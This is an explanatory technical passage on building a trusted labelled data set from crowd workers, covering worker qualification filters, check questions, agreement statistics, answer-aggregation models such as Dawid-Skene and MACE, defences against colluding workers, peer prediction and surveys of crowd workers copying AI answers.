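*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 100 researchers had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 53 had used the platform Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, a developer can restrict a task to workers with a minimum number of approved tasks or a minimum approval rate, the share of their past work that clients accepted.

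Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, tested both filters. He divided workers into 15 groups by approval rate and number of approved tasks, with about 15 workers in each, and gave them two language tasks. Groups with approval rates below 99 percent did poorly on both. On the harder task, marking every mention of two entities in a document, fewer than a quarter of the workers in those groups met his standard. Klie and colleagues cite this study as showing no clear relation between approval rates and quality, despite the clear drop below 99 percent.

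The number of approved tasks mattered less consistently. Kummerfeld concluded that requiring 2,500 instead of the common 5,000 would do little harm to quality. Workers reported on forums that reaching 5,000 took a median of 2.25 months, mostly on badly paid tasks. He suggests a short paid task with few or no entry requirements, after which the developer invites only those who did well. This tests the skill the job needs, whereas an approval rate partly reflects how readily past clients rejected work. Paying for the test means that people who fail it haven't worked for nothing.

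Pay is a small part of the cost of a trusted set. If 36 workers each label 50 candidates and answer ten check questions, at ten seconds an answer, they work for six hours in total. This costs $72 before platform fees at the $12 an hour that Kummerfeld aimed for. It would cost about $15 at the median Mechanical Turk wage he cites, $2.54 an hour, so paying fairly adds less than $60. But higher pay does not guarantee careful work. Workers on his easier task reported earning $22 to $51 an hour, and the groups with lower approval rates still did badly.

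A minimum time per task can stop only the most careless work. Yu and colleagues required at least 5 seconds per task. Kummerfeld asked workers to check their answers if they tried to submit a three-minute task in less than 75 seconds, which lets fast but honest workers carry on. The pilot shows how long the task takes, which helps in setting the minimum.

### Check questions

A check question is an item whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the others. An expert therefore has to label some pictures before the crowd starts. The number of check questions each worker sees determines how well the developer can tell careful workers from careless ones. The table assumes that careful workers are right 90 percent of the time and careless ones 60 percent.

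| Check questions | Correct answers needed | Careful workers who pass | Careless workers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

Ten checks are a reasonable compromise for someone labelling 50 pictures. The checks should cover every class and have answers that no informed person would dispute, because otherwise workers are penalised for disagreeing with the expert. If workers are shown a recorded label and have to judge whether it is right, about half of the checks should have wrong labels, because someone who always clicks "yes" is right 95 percent of the time when only 5 percent of the labels in a collection are wrong.

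Workers learn to recognise checks that look easier than the other pictures or that keep coming back. Volkov and colleagues secretly gave the same pictures to several annotators to compare their work, and the annotators sometimes found out when they discussed difficult cases. Crowd workers also talk to each other on forums. Checks are harder to spot when they come from the same source as the candidates, and using more of them also helps. If an expert labels 40 pictures to use as checks and each of the 36 workers sees ten of them, only nine workers see any one check.

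### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which two workers agree can be misleading. Suppose two workers judge whether 100 recorded labels are right. They both say "right" for 88 and "wrong" for 2, and each says "wrong" for 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90 percent. But each says "right" 93 percent of the time, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on $0.93^2 + 0.07^2$, or about 87 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

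$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.23$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If both workers had used the two answers equally often, the same 90 percent would have given a kappa of 0.8.

Cohen's kappa compares two people who have labelled the same items. In a crowd, each worker sees only some of the pictures, so Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable. It is

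$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for any number of workers and for missing answers. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.10 and $D_e$ about 0.13, which gives an alpha of 0.24.

Krippendorff regards values of at least 0.8 as reliable and values from 0.667 to 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Klie and colleagues point out that such cutoffs are arbitrary. In *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, pairs of experts agreed on 96 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.89.

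High agreement shows that workers answer consistently, but they also do so when they share a mistake. If every worker labels anything floating on water as a ship, and they agree on all the other pictures, kappa and alpha for the whole collection will both be 1 even though every seaplane on water is mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues found that some of their corrected labels were wrong even though all five workers had agreed on them.

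### Filtering until workers agree

Yu and colleagues collected five answers per tweet from about 2,500 workers with approval rates above 95 percent, a threshold that admits many of the workers who did poorly in Kummerfeld's tests. They then repeated three steps for each batch:

1. They estimated each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers.
2. They discarded all the answers of the worker with the lowest score.
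3. They recalculated alpha, and stopped once it reached 0.6.

The final alpha averaged 0.68. Yu and colleagues say they discarded about 30 percent of the answers for failing basic checks or looking like random clicks. Each tweet ended up with an average of only 2.5 answers.

This alpha probably overstates how well new workers would agree, because the researchers removed workers until it was high enough. It is also weak evidence that the labels are accurate. The workers' labels matched those from a group of language models on only 36 percent of the tweets. For about half of the tweets, one group answered "less than a day" and the other "more than 30 days", so at least one of them was wrong.

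The procedure may also have removed people who were right or who reasonably disagreed. Yu and colleagues wanted a diverse group because people of different ages and educational backgrounds interpret such tweets differently, but a filter based on agreement tends to remove whoever differs from the majority. Dropping disputed items similarly leaves the trusted set with the easiest pictures in each class, and a detector may then flag unusual but sound ones. Klie and colleagues advise finding out why people disagree before removing anything, and improving the instructions where possible.

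It is safer to remove workers who fail clear check questions and keep everyone else's answers, including those that disagree. Some questions, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, have no single right answer, and for these the developer can record how the votes split.

### Expert review of disputes

For the 360 candidates, the developer could accept a label when at least four of the five workers choose it and send the other pictures to an expert. If each worker is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the expert will see about 30 pictures. Pictures where the workers agree on a label other than the recorded one are also worth checking, as is a random sample of the rest.

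The expert sometimes needs information from outside the photograph. Volkov and colleagues suspected that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a nearly identical species, and confirmed it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Experts can also be too lenient. Klie and colleagues describe TACRED, a collection of sentences labelled with the relations between people and organisations. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated an error rate of 6.7 percent, but other researchers later checked the whole collection and found 23.9 percent. Chance cannot explain the gap. At the higher rate, 300 examples should contain about 72 errors, give or take 15, and the creators found about 20. They probably applied a looser standard or missed errors, so a larger sample would not have helped much, although Klie and colleagues treat the case as a lesson about small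 samples.

A model's answer can serve as a second opinion. In an earlier study by Volkov and colleagues' group, trained annotators rechecked difficult pictures where their answers differed from those of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half of the time. Experts should see the model's answer only after giving their own, because a suggested label influences them just as it influences crowd workers.

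## Combining several workers' answers into one label

The simplest way to combine several answers is majority vote, which takes the answer that most workers gave. Suppose a question has two choices and each worker has the same chance $p$ of being right, whatever the others answer. With three workers, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each worker is right 80 percent of the time, the majority of three is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6 percent. The table gives the majority's percentage accuracy for larger groups.

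| Workers | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 80% | Each right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| 9 | 73.3 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| 13 | 77.1 | 99.3 | 99.99 |

Each label needs far fewer answers when the workers are more accurate. Three workers who are each right 90 percent of the time do nearly as well as nine who are each right 80 percent of the time.

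Adding a fourth worker to three does not improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties. The fourth answer either leaves the majority in place or turns a two-to-one vote into a tie. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) reports this effect on real data, where accuracy levelled off or even dropped when the number of workers went from odd to even. With ten classes, majority vote usually does better than the table suggests because wrong answers are split among several classes. That advantage disappears if all the workers confuse the same two classes.

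The table also assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) used about 51 answers for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. The workers were right 95 percent of the time on average, so if their mistakes were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. But the majority disagreed with the official label on 78 pictures. Some of those labels may be errors, since Northcutt and colleagues judged 54 labels in the same test set to be wrong. The other pictures mislead most people, so another worker would probably be misled too.

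### Giving better workers more weight

Majority vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. If the developer knows each worker's accuracy $p_i$ on a two-choice question, and their mistakes are independent, the best rule gives each vote the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. This is the log-odds of the worker being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the proof that this rule is optimal to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982.

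Suppose one worker is right 95 percent of the time and two others are each right 70 percent of the time. Their weights are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85, so the combined label always matches the first worker's answer and is right 95 percent of the time. A simple majority vote would be right only 89 percent of the time. Four of the weaker workers have a combined weight of 3.39 and can outvote the strong one if they all agree. A worker who guesses at random gets a weight of zero.

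Check questions can provide each worker's accuracy, but ten questions give only a rough estimate. A worker who answers all ten correctly would get an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every worker's record avoids this. The perfect worker's odds are then 11 to 1, which gives a weight of 2.40, and a worker with eight right answers gets a weight of 1.10.

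Weighting workers by how often they agree with the vote does not always improve on majority vote. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated a rule from a working system. Each worker's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted vote and falls by 0.1 when they disagree, up to a maximum of 2. The simulated crowd had five good workers, five mediocre ones who were right 58 to 72 percent of the time, and two who were wrong at least half the time. Anyone who agrees more often than not eventually reaches the maximum, so the typical good worker and the typical mediocre one both ended with a weight of 2. With three answers per item, the rule was exactly as accurate as majority vote.

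### Estimating each worker's errors without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate workers' error rates without knowing any of the true answers. They had patient records in mind, but crowdsourcing poses the same problem. Their model gives each worker $w$ a table of errors, in which $e^w_{c,a}$ is the probability that the worker answers $a$ when the true class is $c$. This resembles the corruption matrix in gold loss correction, except that every worker has their own. If a share $\pi_c$ of the items belongs to class $c$, the probability that an item's true class is $c$, given the answers $a_w$, is proportional to

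$$\pi_c \prod_w e^w_{c,\,a_w}$$

The method alternates between estimating the tables and estimating the true labels, because each would be easy to estimate if the other were known. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, uses them to estimate the tables, uses the tables to re-estimate the labels, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

Suppose three workers label nine pictures of cats and dogs:

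| Pictures | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 and 4 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| 3 and 5 | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| 6, 7 and 8 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 9 | cat | dog | dog | dog |

The majority finds five cats and four dogs. Measured against those labels, the workers' tables are:

| Worker | Cats called "cat" | Cats called "dog" | Dogs called "cat" | Dogs called "dog" |
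|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Ben | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Cal | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Ben and Cal often call cats dogs, so their two votes for "dog" on picture 9 are weaker evidence than they look. The model compares

$$\text{cat: } \tfrac59 \times 1 \times \tfrac25 \times \tfrac25 \approx 0.089, \qquad \text{dog: } \tfrac49 \times \tfrac14 \times 1 \times 1 \approx 0.111.$$

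The probability of "cat" is $0.089 / (0.089 + 0.111)$, or 44 percent. The other eight pictures keep their labels. When the model recalculates the tables in the next round, it counts picture 9 as 0.44 of a cat and 0.56 of a dog. This makes Ana look more accurate, and the probability of "cat" rises to 66 percent. It reaches 79 percent after a third round and keeps rising towards 100.

"Cat" is a reasonable guess, but nine pictures are too few to justify that much confidence. Ana may have made just one mistake. With so little data, the model's probabilities are useful for ranking doubtful items but not as error rates.

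The method cannot correct a mistake that most workers share. If nearly everyone labels seaplanes as ships, the provisional label for those images will be "ship". The method will then count that answer as correct in the workers' tables, and record an error for the one worker who labels the seaplanes correctly.

### A simpler model of careless workers

With ten classes, each worker's table has 90 independent numbers. A worker who labels 50 pictures sees about five from each class, which is far too few to estimate them. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), the model that Hovy and colleagues introduced, needs only ten numbers per worker. It assumes that worker $j$ gives the true label with probability $\theta_j$ and otherwise picks a label without regard to the picture, choosing label $a$ with probability $\xi_{j,a}$. The chance of answer $a$ when the true class is $c$ is therefore

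$$\theta_j\,[a = c] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{j,a}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. MACE estimates these numbers and the labels by alternating, much as Dawid and Skene do.

A worker with a $\theta$ of 0.2 who otherwise always clicks the first option, "aircraft", will give that answer for every aircraft and for 80 percent of everything else, so it is weak evidence of an aircraft. But under the model, an answer of "truck" from the same worker is proof of a truck, because this worker chooses "truck" only after recognising one. Real people also make honest mistakes, which the model leaves out. Hovy and colleagues made this simplification to keep the model from fitting coincidental patterns.

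$\theta$ is a good guide to which workers are reliable. On three language tasks, its correlation with workers' true accuracy was 0.90 or 0.91, using a version of the model built on the assumption that workers are either careful or careless. A worker's average Cohen's kappa with the other workers had correlations with true accuracy of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. Yu and colleagues used $\theta$ as a competence score to decide which workers to drop.

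Careless workers can still be right most of the time when one class is common. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues) studied answers from an online game in which players classify phrases in a text. Seven players had admitted to answering without trying. They almost always chose the most common of the four classes, and the most accurate of them was right about three quarters of the time. For one of these players, MACE estimated a $\theta$ of zero. The rows of the same player's Dawid-Skene table were nearly identical, so the player's answers had almost no effect on the estimated probability of each class.

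### When these models beat majority vote

Wullschleger and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets. The last three columns give the F1 of the combined labels, averaged over the classes, in percent.

| Data set | Answers per item | Average worker accuracy | Majority | Dawid-Skene | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 73 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 79.8 |
| Lookalike animals | 5.0 | 66 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.3 |
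| Film reviews | 5.6 | 77 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 10 | 84 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 training pictures | 3 | 82 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 51 | 95 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The models help most when workers differ widely in skill. On the music clips, the majority answer was less accurate than the average worker, presumably because some of the people who labelled the most clips were among the worst. Dawid-Skene has an advantage on the lookalike animals because workers confuse particular pairs of species, a pattern MACE cannot represent. On the CIFAR-10 training pictures, with three answers per picture, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than a plain majority vote, probably because many of the 747 workers labelled too few pictures for the model to estimate their tables well.

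Paun and colleagues found the same pattern. On the game data, majority vote was 88 percent accurate, MACE 93 percent and Dawid-Skene 94 percent. But on two small collections labelled by mostly skilled workers, none of the models was more accurate than majority vote.

In Beskorovainyi's simulation, Dawid-Skene beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points, and by 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two workers who were usually wrong. A simple text classifier trained on labels that each combined three answers also did better with Dawid-Skene, with an F1 of 0.973 compared with 0.956 for majority vote. The simulation matched Dawid-Skene's assumption that workers make mistakes independently, so the advantage is likely to be smaller with real workers.

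For a trusted set with ten classes and about 50 pictures per worker, MACE or weights from the check questions are a better choice than full error tables. MACE can take the check questions' known answers as fixed, and Hovy and colleagues found that this improved its other labels. A developer can also run majority vote and have an expert look at any picture where the two methods disagree.

### Accepting only unanimous answers

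For a trusted set, getting the accepted labels right matters more than labelling every picture, so the developer can discard doubtful pictures as long as enough remain. Most users of crowd labels, by contrast, want an answer for every item.

Suppose workers see a picture with its recorded label and say whether the label is right. Ninety percent of the labels are right, and workers judge correctly 80 percent of the time. The developer keeps a picture only if three workers all say "yes". A rightly labelled picture passes with probability $0.8^3$, or 0.512, and a wrongly labelled one with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.008. The share of pictures kept is

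$$0.9 \times 0.512 + 0.1 \times 0.008 \approx 0.46,$$

and only 0.2 percent of those have a wrong label. To end up with 300 pictures, the developer needs about 650 candidates and 1,950 answers.

Now suppose a tenth of the wrongly labelled pictures, such as seaplanes labelled "ship", fool every worker. These make up 1 percent of the candidates, and all of them pass. The share of wrong labels among the kept pictures rises to 2.3 percent, or about seven in 300. The table compares this rule with others.

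| Rule | Candidates kept | Wrong labels, independent mistakes | Wrong labels, a tenth fool everyone | Answers needed for 300 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 82% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1,100 |
| All of 3 | 46% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1,950 |
| Majority of 5 | 85% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1,760 |
| All of 5 | 29% | 0.01% | 3.3% | 5,090 |
| Majority of 13 | 89% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4,360 |

Adding workers barely helps when they make the same mistakes. A majority vote leaves at least 1.1 percent of the labels wrong, however many people answer. Requiring five unanimous answers makes the trusted set worse, because the rule rejects most of the clear pictures and none of the misleading ones. Adding workers also does little against clean-label poisons, since every inspector sees a picture that matches its label, or against answers that several workers copied from AI models, which *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing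 Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes as strongly correlated.

Requiring unanimous answers favours easy pictures, as does any rule that drops disputed ones. Suppose a tenth of the aircraft are seaplanes, all the labels are right, and workers accept "aircraft" 95 percent of the time for ordinary planes but only half the time for seaplanes. If three workers must all accept the label, the rule keeps 86 percent of the ordinary planes and 12.5 percent of the seaplanes. A representative trusted set with 30 aircraft would contain three seaplanes, but a set collected this way will more often than not contain none.

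Hovy and colleagues raised accuracy by dropping the items whose labels were least certain under MACE. On the sentence task, accuracy was 93 percent over all items, 96 percent over the most certain nine tenths, and 98 percent over the most certain three quarters. Requiring a larger majority raised accuracy less and removed more items. Both methods remove the hardest items first, so the developer should set quotas for each class and known subgroup, and send doubtful pictures from a group with few examples to an expert instead of discarding them.

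### When to buy another answer

Asking for a fixed number of answers wastes money on pictures that are already settled. Under the unanimity rule, a picture fails at the first "no", so the developer can stop asking about it then. This reduces the average number of answers per candidate from 3 to 2.3, and the total from 1,950 to about 1,510.

A better approach is to use each answer to update the probability that a label is right. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a labelling system that does this and uses the probability as a confidence score. In the example, 90 percent of the labels are right, so the odds that a label is right start at 9 to 1. A worker who judges correctly 80 percent of the time is four times as likely to say "yes" to a right label as to a wrong one, so each "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 and each "no" divides them by 4.

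| "Yes" answers minus "no" answers | Probability that the label is right |
|---|---|
| +3 | 99.8% |
| +2 | 99.3% |
| +1 | 97.3% |
| 0 | 90% |
| −1 | 69% |
| −2 | 36% |

Four "yes" answers and one "no" are as convincing as three "yes" answers, but the unanimity rule would reject the picture with the "no". The developer can therefore use these rules:

- Accept the label once "yes" leads by three.
- Send the picture to an expert, or discard it, once "no" leads by two.
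- Do the same if neither has happened after seven answers.
- Otherwise, buy another answer.

If mistakes are independent, this rule accepts 78 percent of the candidates, and 0.2 percent of the accepted labels are wrong, the same as with three unanimous answers. It takes 4.1 answers per candidate on average, so 300 accepted pictures need about 390 candidates and 1,580 answers. From the 360 candidates in the earlier plan, it would accept about 280 and leave 80 for the expert, who would confirm about 45 of those labels. The total of about 325 pictures is more than the 300 needed, although some classes may still have fewer than 30.

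The money saved is small. At ten seconds an answer and $12 an hour, 1,950 answers cost $65 and 1,580 cost $53. Needing fewer candidate pictures matters more when they have to come from a source that an attacker cannot reach, because such pictures are harder to obtain than answers.

Workers differ in accuracy, so in practice an answer from a more accurate worker should change the odds more. The developer should also require a larger lead if the detector cannot tolerate bad examples. MW-Net tolerates some random errors, so a lead of two answers would probably be enough for it.

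When workers split evenly on a picture, it needs an expert, even though the formula still gives its label a 90 percent chance of being right. Workers who are right 80 percent of the time split three to three on only 8 percent of pictures, so a split suggests the picture is unusually hard and the assumed accuracy does not apply to it. Models that estimate each item's difficulty are a less dependable guide, since Wullschleger and colleagues found those estimates less reliable than estimates of workers' ability.

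Some pictures should go to an expert however the workers vote. In Beskorovainyi's system, an item goes to expert review when a worker abstains or says that it belongs to a different category. An expert should also review every picture in a group where an expert has already found the crowd to be wrong. For example, if an expert finds that workers accept "ship" for seaplanes, an expert should label every picture of something floating on water, and paying for more worker votes on those pictures is a waste.

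## Careless workers, hostile workers and workers who use AI

Bad answers do the most harm when they agree, because experts only see the pictures that workers disagree about. Careless workers click at random, so they rarely agree on a wrong label. Hostile workers can choose a wrong label together in advance, and one person with many accounts can submit it from all of them. Workers who copy from the same AI model are mostly right, but when the model is wrong, they all give the same wrong label.

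Suppose five workers each assign a picture to one of ten classes, and the developer accepts any label that at least four of them choose. Honest workers are right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other classes. The table gives the share of all pictures accepted with a wrong label.

| What the other workers do | They are 20% of the crowd | They are 50% of the crowd |
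|---|---|---|
| Click at random | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| All give the same wrong label | 0.8% | 19% |
| Copy a model that is right 95% of the time | 0.04% | 1.0% |

Random clicking mainly costs money. If half of the crowd clicks randomly, the share of pictures that pass with the right label falls from 92 to 19 percent, and nearly all the others go to the expert. If half of the crowd copies from the model, more than 93 percent still pass with the right label, but the wrong labels that get through are mostly the model's mistakes. For example, if the model labels seaplanes as ships, the errors will be concentrated in pictures of seaplanes.

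Check questions catch random clickers, but people who run several accounts can spot the check questions that repeat and answer those correctly. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a defence that groups workers with similar answers and uses check questions to test whole groups. Network addresses can also reveal people with several accounts. Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey on two platforms for *A Penny for Your Prompts* and found that 41 percent of the participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

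### When most of the workers are hostile

Majority vote fails once hostile workers outnumber honest ones. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a developer can still find the good items by judging some of them personally. In the simplest version, $n$ workers rate $n$ items. At least $\alpha n$ of the workers are reliable. The rest can collude, and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave. The developer wants the best $\beta n$ items. Each worker rates $k$ items chosen at random, and the developer rates $k_0$. If

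$$k \ge \frac{C_1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\epsilon^4} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k_0 \ge \frac{C_2\,\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

for certain constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, then with 99 percent probability the developer can pick $\beta n$ items whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best ones. Neither number depends on $n$, so the developer does no more work for a million items than for ten thousand.

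The method assumes that reliable workers roughly agree with each other and so form one large group. Hostile workers can form groups of the same size, but if a fraction $\alpha$ of the workers are reliable, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ such groups in total, which means three if 30 percent are reliable. The developer compares each group's ratings with their own on some random items and keeps the group that matches best. Finding the groups is the hard part, because two workers have seldom rated the same items. The algorithm therefore estimates the missing ratings, relying on the reliable workers' complete ratings being similar.

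The developer's own ratings are essential if fewer than half of the workers are reliable. Hostile workers could copy the pattern of the reliable ratings but shuffle the items, for example by praising item 12 when reliable workers would praise item 7. Both groups would then look equally consistent, and the developer could not tell which was honest by collecting more ratings from workers.

The proof assumes that reliable workers make independent mistakes and rank the items roughly as the developer would, although some may be harsher than others. If they all accept seaplanes as ships, they rank those pictures wrongly and the guarantee weakens.

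The workload is modest only for a very large collection. Suppose half of the items are good, 40 percent of the workers are reliable, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If both constants are set to 1, the developer rates about 780 items and each worker more than 300,000, though these figures give only a rough idea of scale. Steinhardt and colleagues say the workers' figure can probably be improved but the developer's is close to the minimum. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 also allows one bad item in ten, which is far too many for most of the detectors described earlier. Someone who needs 300 trusted pictures and expects a mostly hostile crowd would do better to have an expert label them all.

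*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), by the same three researchers, applies this reasoning to data from any source. It assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the data is genuine, that the rest could be anything, and that the developer has a few verified examples. The algorithm uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and then uses the verified examples to choose one. Choosing among $m$ answers takes a number of verified examples proportional to $\log m$, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of examples.

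The drawback is that the estimates can be inaccurate. When the genuine fraction of the data, $\alpha$, is at most half, the error in an estimated average can be around $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the genuine data. If a tenth of the data is genuine, the error can be about three times the spread. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that a list of such inaccurate estimates also makes the final answer inaccurate, and describes the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data as an open question.

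*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) shows how a few expert answers can be used to remove hostile workers. Suppose a fifth of a large crowd is reliable, and reliable workers are wrong at most 1 percent of the time on any yes-or-no question. A wrong answer can then get at most 80.2 percent of the votes, with 80 percent from hostile workers and 0.2 percent from reliable workers' mistakes. If more workers than that agree, the answer must be right. If fewer agree, the developer asks the expert and drops everyone who got the question wrong, which removes at least about a fifth of the crowd. Hostile workers therefore have to answer correctly or be removed, and the number of expert answers needed does not grow with the amount of data.

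However, the proof requires the reliable workers' error rate to be less than a sixteenth of their share of the crowd, or 1.25 percent in this example. The people who labelled the CIFAR-10 test pictures were wrong about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, the theorem would apply only if more than 80 percent of the crowd were reliable, and majority vote already works well in such a crowd.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

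Peer prediction pays or scores workers without using known answers. It assumes that people who look carefully at the same picture will give related answers, so an honest answer helps predict what others say. Paying workers just for agreeing does not work, because they could all answer "cat" every time and earn the maximum. A common solution is to reward two workers for agreeing on the same picture and subtract how often their answers match on different pictures.

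Suppose half of the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and two honest workers are each right 90 percent of the time. They agree on the same picture 82 percent of the time, and their answers on two different pictures match 50 percent of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.32. Two workers who always answer "cat" match 100 percent of the time in both cases and score 0. Two workers who copy the same AI model also agree on every picture, but their answers on different pictures match only 50 percent of the time, so they score 0.50, more than the honest workers.

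In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues fix this by having the developer run an AI model on the same questions and compare workers' answers only between questions to which the model gave the same answer. Among pictures the model calls cats, the copiers always say "cat", so their answers match just as often on different pictures as on the same one. The table assumes the model is right 80 percent of the time and the copiers use the developer's model.

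| Two workers who | Ordinary score | Score adjusted for the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each picture themselves | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Copy the model | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always answer "cat" | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the adjusted score on labels for 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 human preferences between two AI answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters: up to a fifth copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common label. The table gives the AUC for telling real workers from cheaters.

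| Labels | Simple agreement | Dawid-Skene | Ordinary peer prediction | Adjusted for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made little difference on the comments but a large difference on the preferences. In the worst tenth of the trials on preferences, the other methods scored 0.45 or less, which is worse than guessing, while the adjusted score could reach 0.77. Running the model on half of the questions was usually enough to beat ordinary peer prediction. But older methods such as Dawid-Skene often did better when all the cheaters answered at random or favoured the most common label.

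These results depend on the developer correctly guessing which model the workers use. When the workers used a different model, the copied answers often remained strongly related to the honest ones even after the adjustment. The adjustment also stops working when the model is very accurate. If the model in the example were right on every picture, the honest workers would score 0 too, because their answers would add nothing to the model's. The method therefore works better for collecting preferences and judgments of tone than for labelling pictures of frogs and trucks.

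For pictures like these, check questions are simpler than peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared schemes that pay workers only for their answers to check questions with schemes that also use peer prediction. Under the conditions it studied, adding peer prediction did not reduce the number of check questions needed to make honesty the workers' best strategy.

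### How many workers use AI

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. The most common signs were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. Only five had used automated detectors. The survey counts researchers who had seen such answers at least once, so it does not show what share of answers came from AI. Researchers who worry about AI use were also more likely to take part.

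Completion time may be a poor way to detect AI use. Xu and Malkin recorded copying, pasting and typing in a survey of 250 people in mid-2025 and asked participants whether they had used AI. Based on this evidence, 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk appeared to have used AI in the main version of the survey. The suspected users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. When copy and paste were blocked on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions, and at least 27 percent still seemed to have used AI.

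Most of this evidence concerns free text, whereas labelling a picture usually takes one click. Xu and Malkin's survey included one multiple-choice question that tested whether participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67 percent of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91 percent of the other participants. Many of the suspected users had probably pasted in AI text for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. On a picture-labelling task, such people would mostly make random errors.

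The best evidence on AI use in multiple-choice answers comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of those workers' 712,930 study submissions. The workers had received AI help on 1 percent of their submissions, and about half of those (roughly 0.5 percent of all submissions) involved help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-form answer.

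That is reassuring, but the true rate could be higher, because the researchers could not see workers' use of other chatbots, and three quarters of these workers also used them. It could also be lower, because the researchers recruited only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The figures average over all kinds of study, and the rate for labelling tasks may differ.

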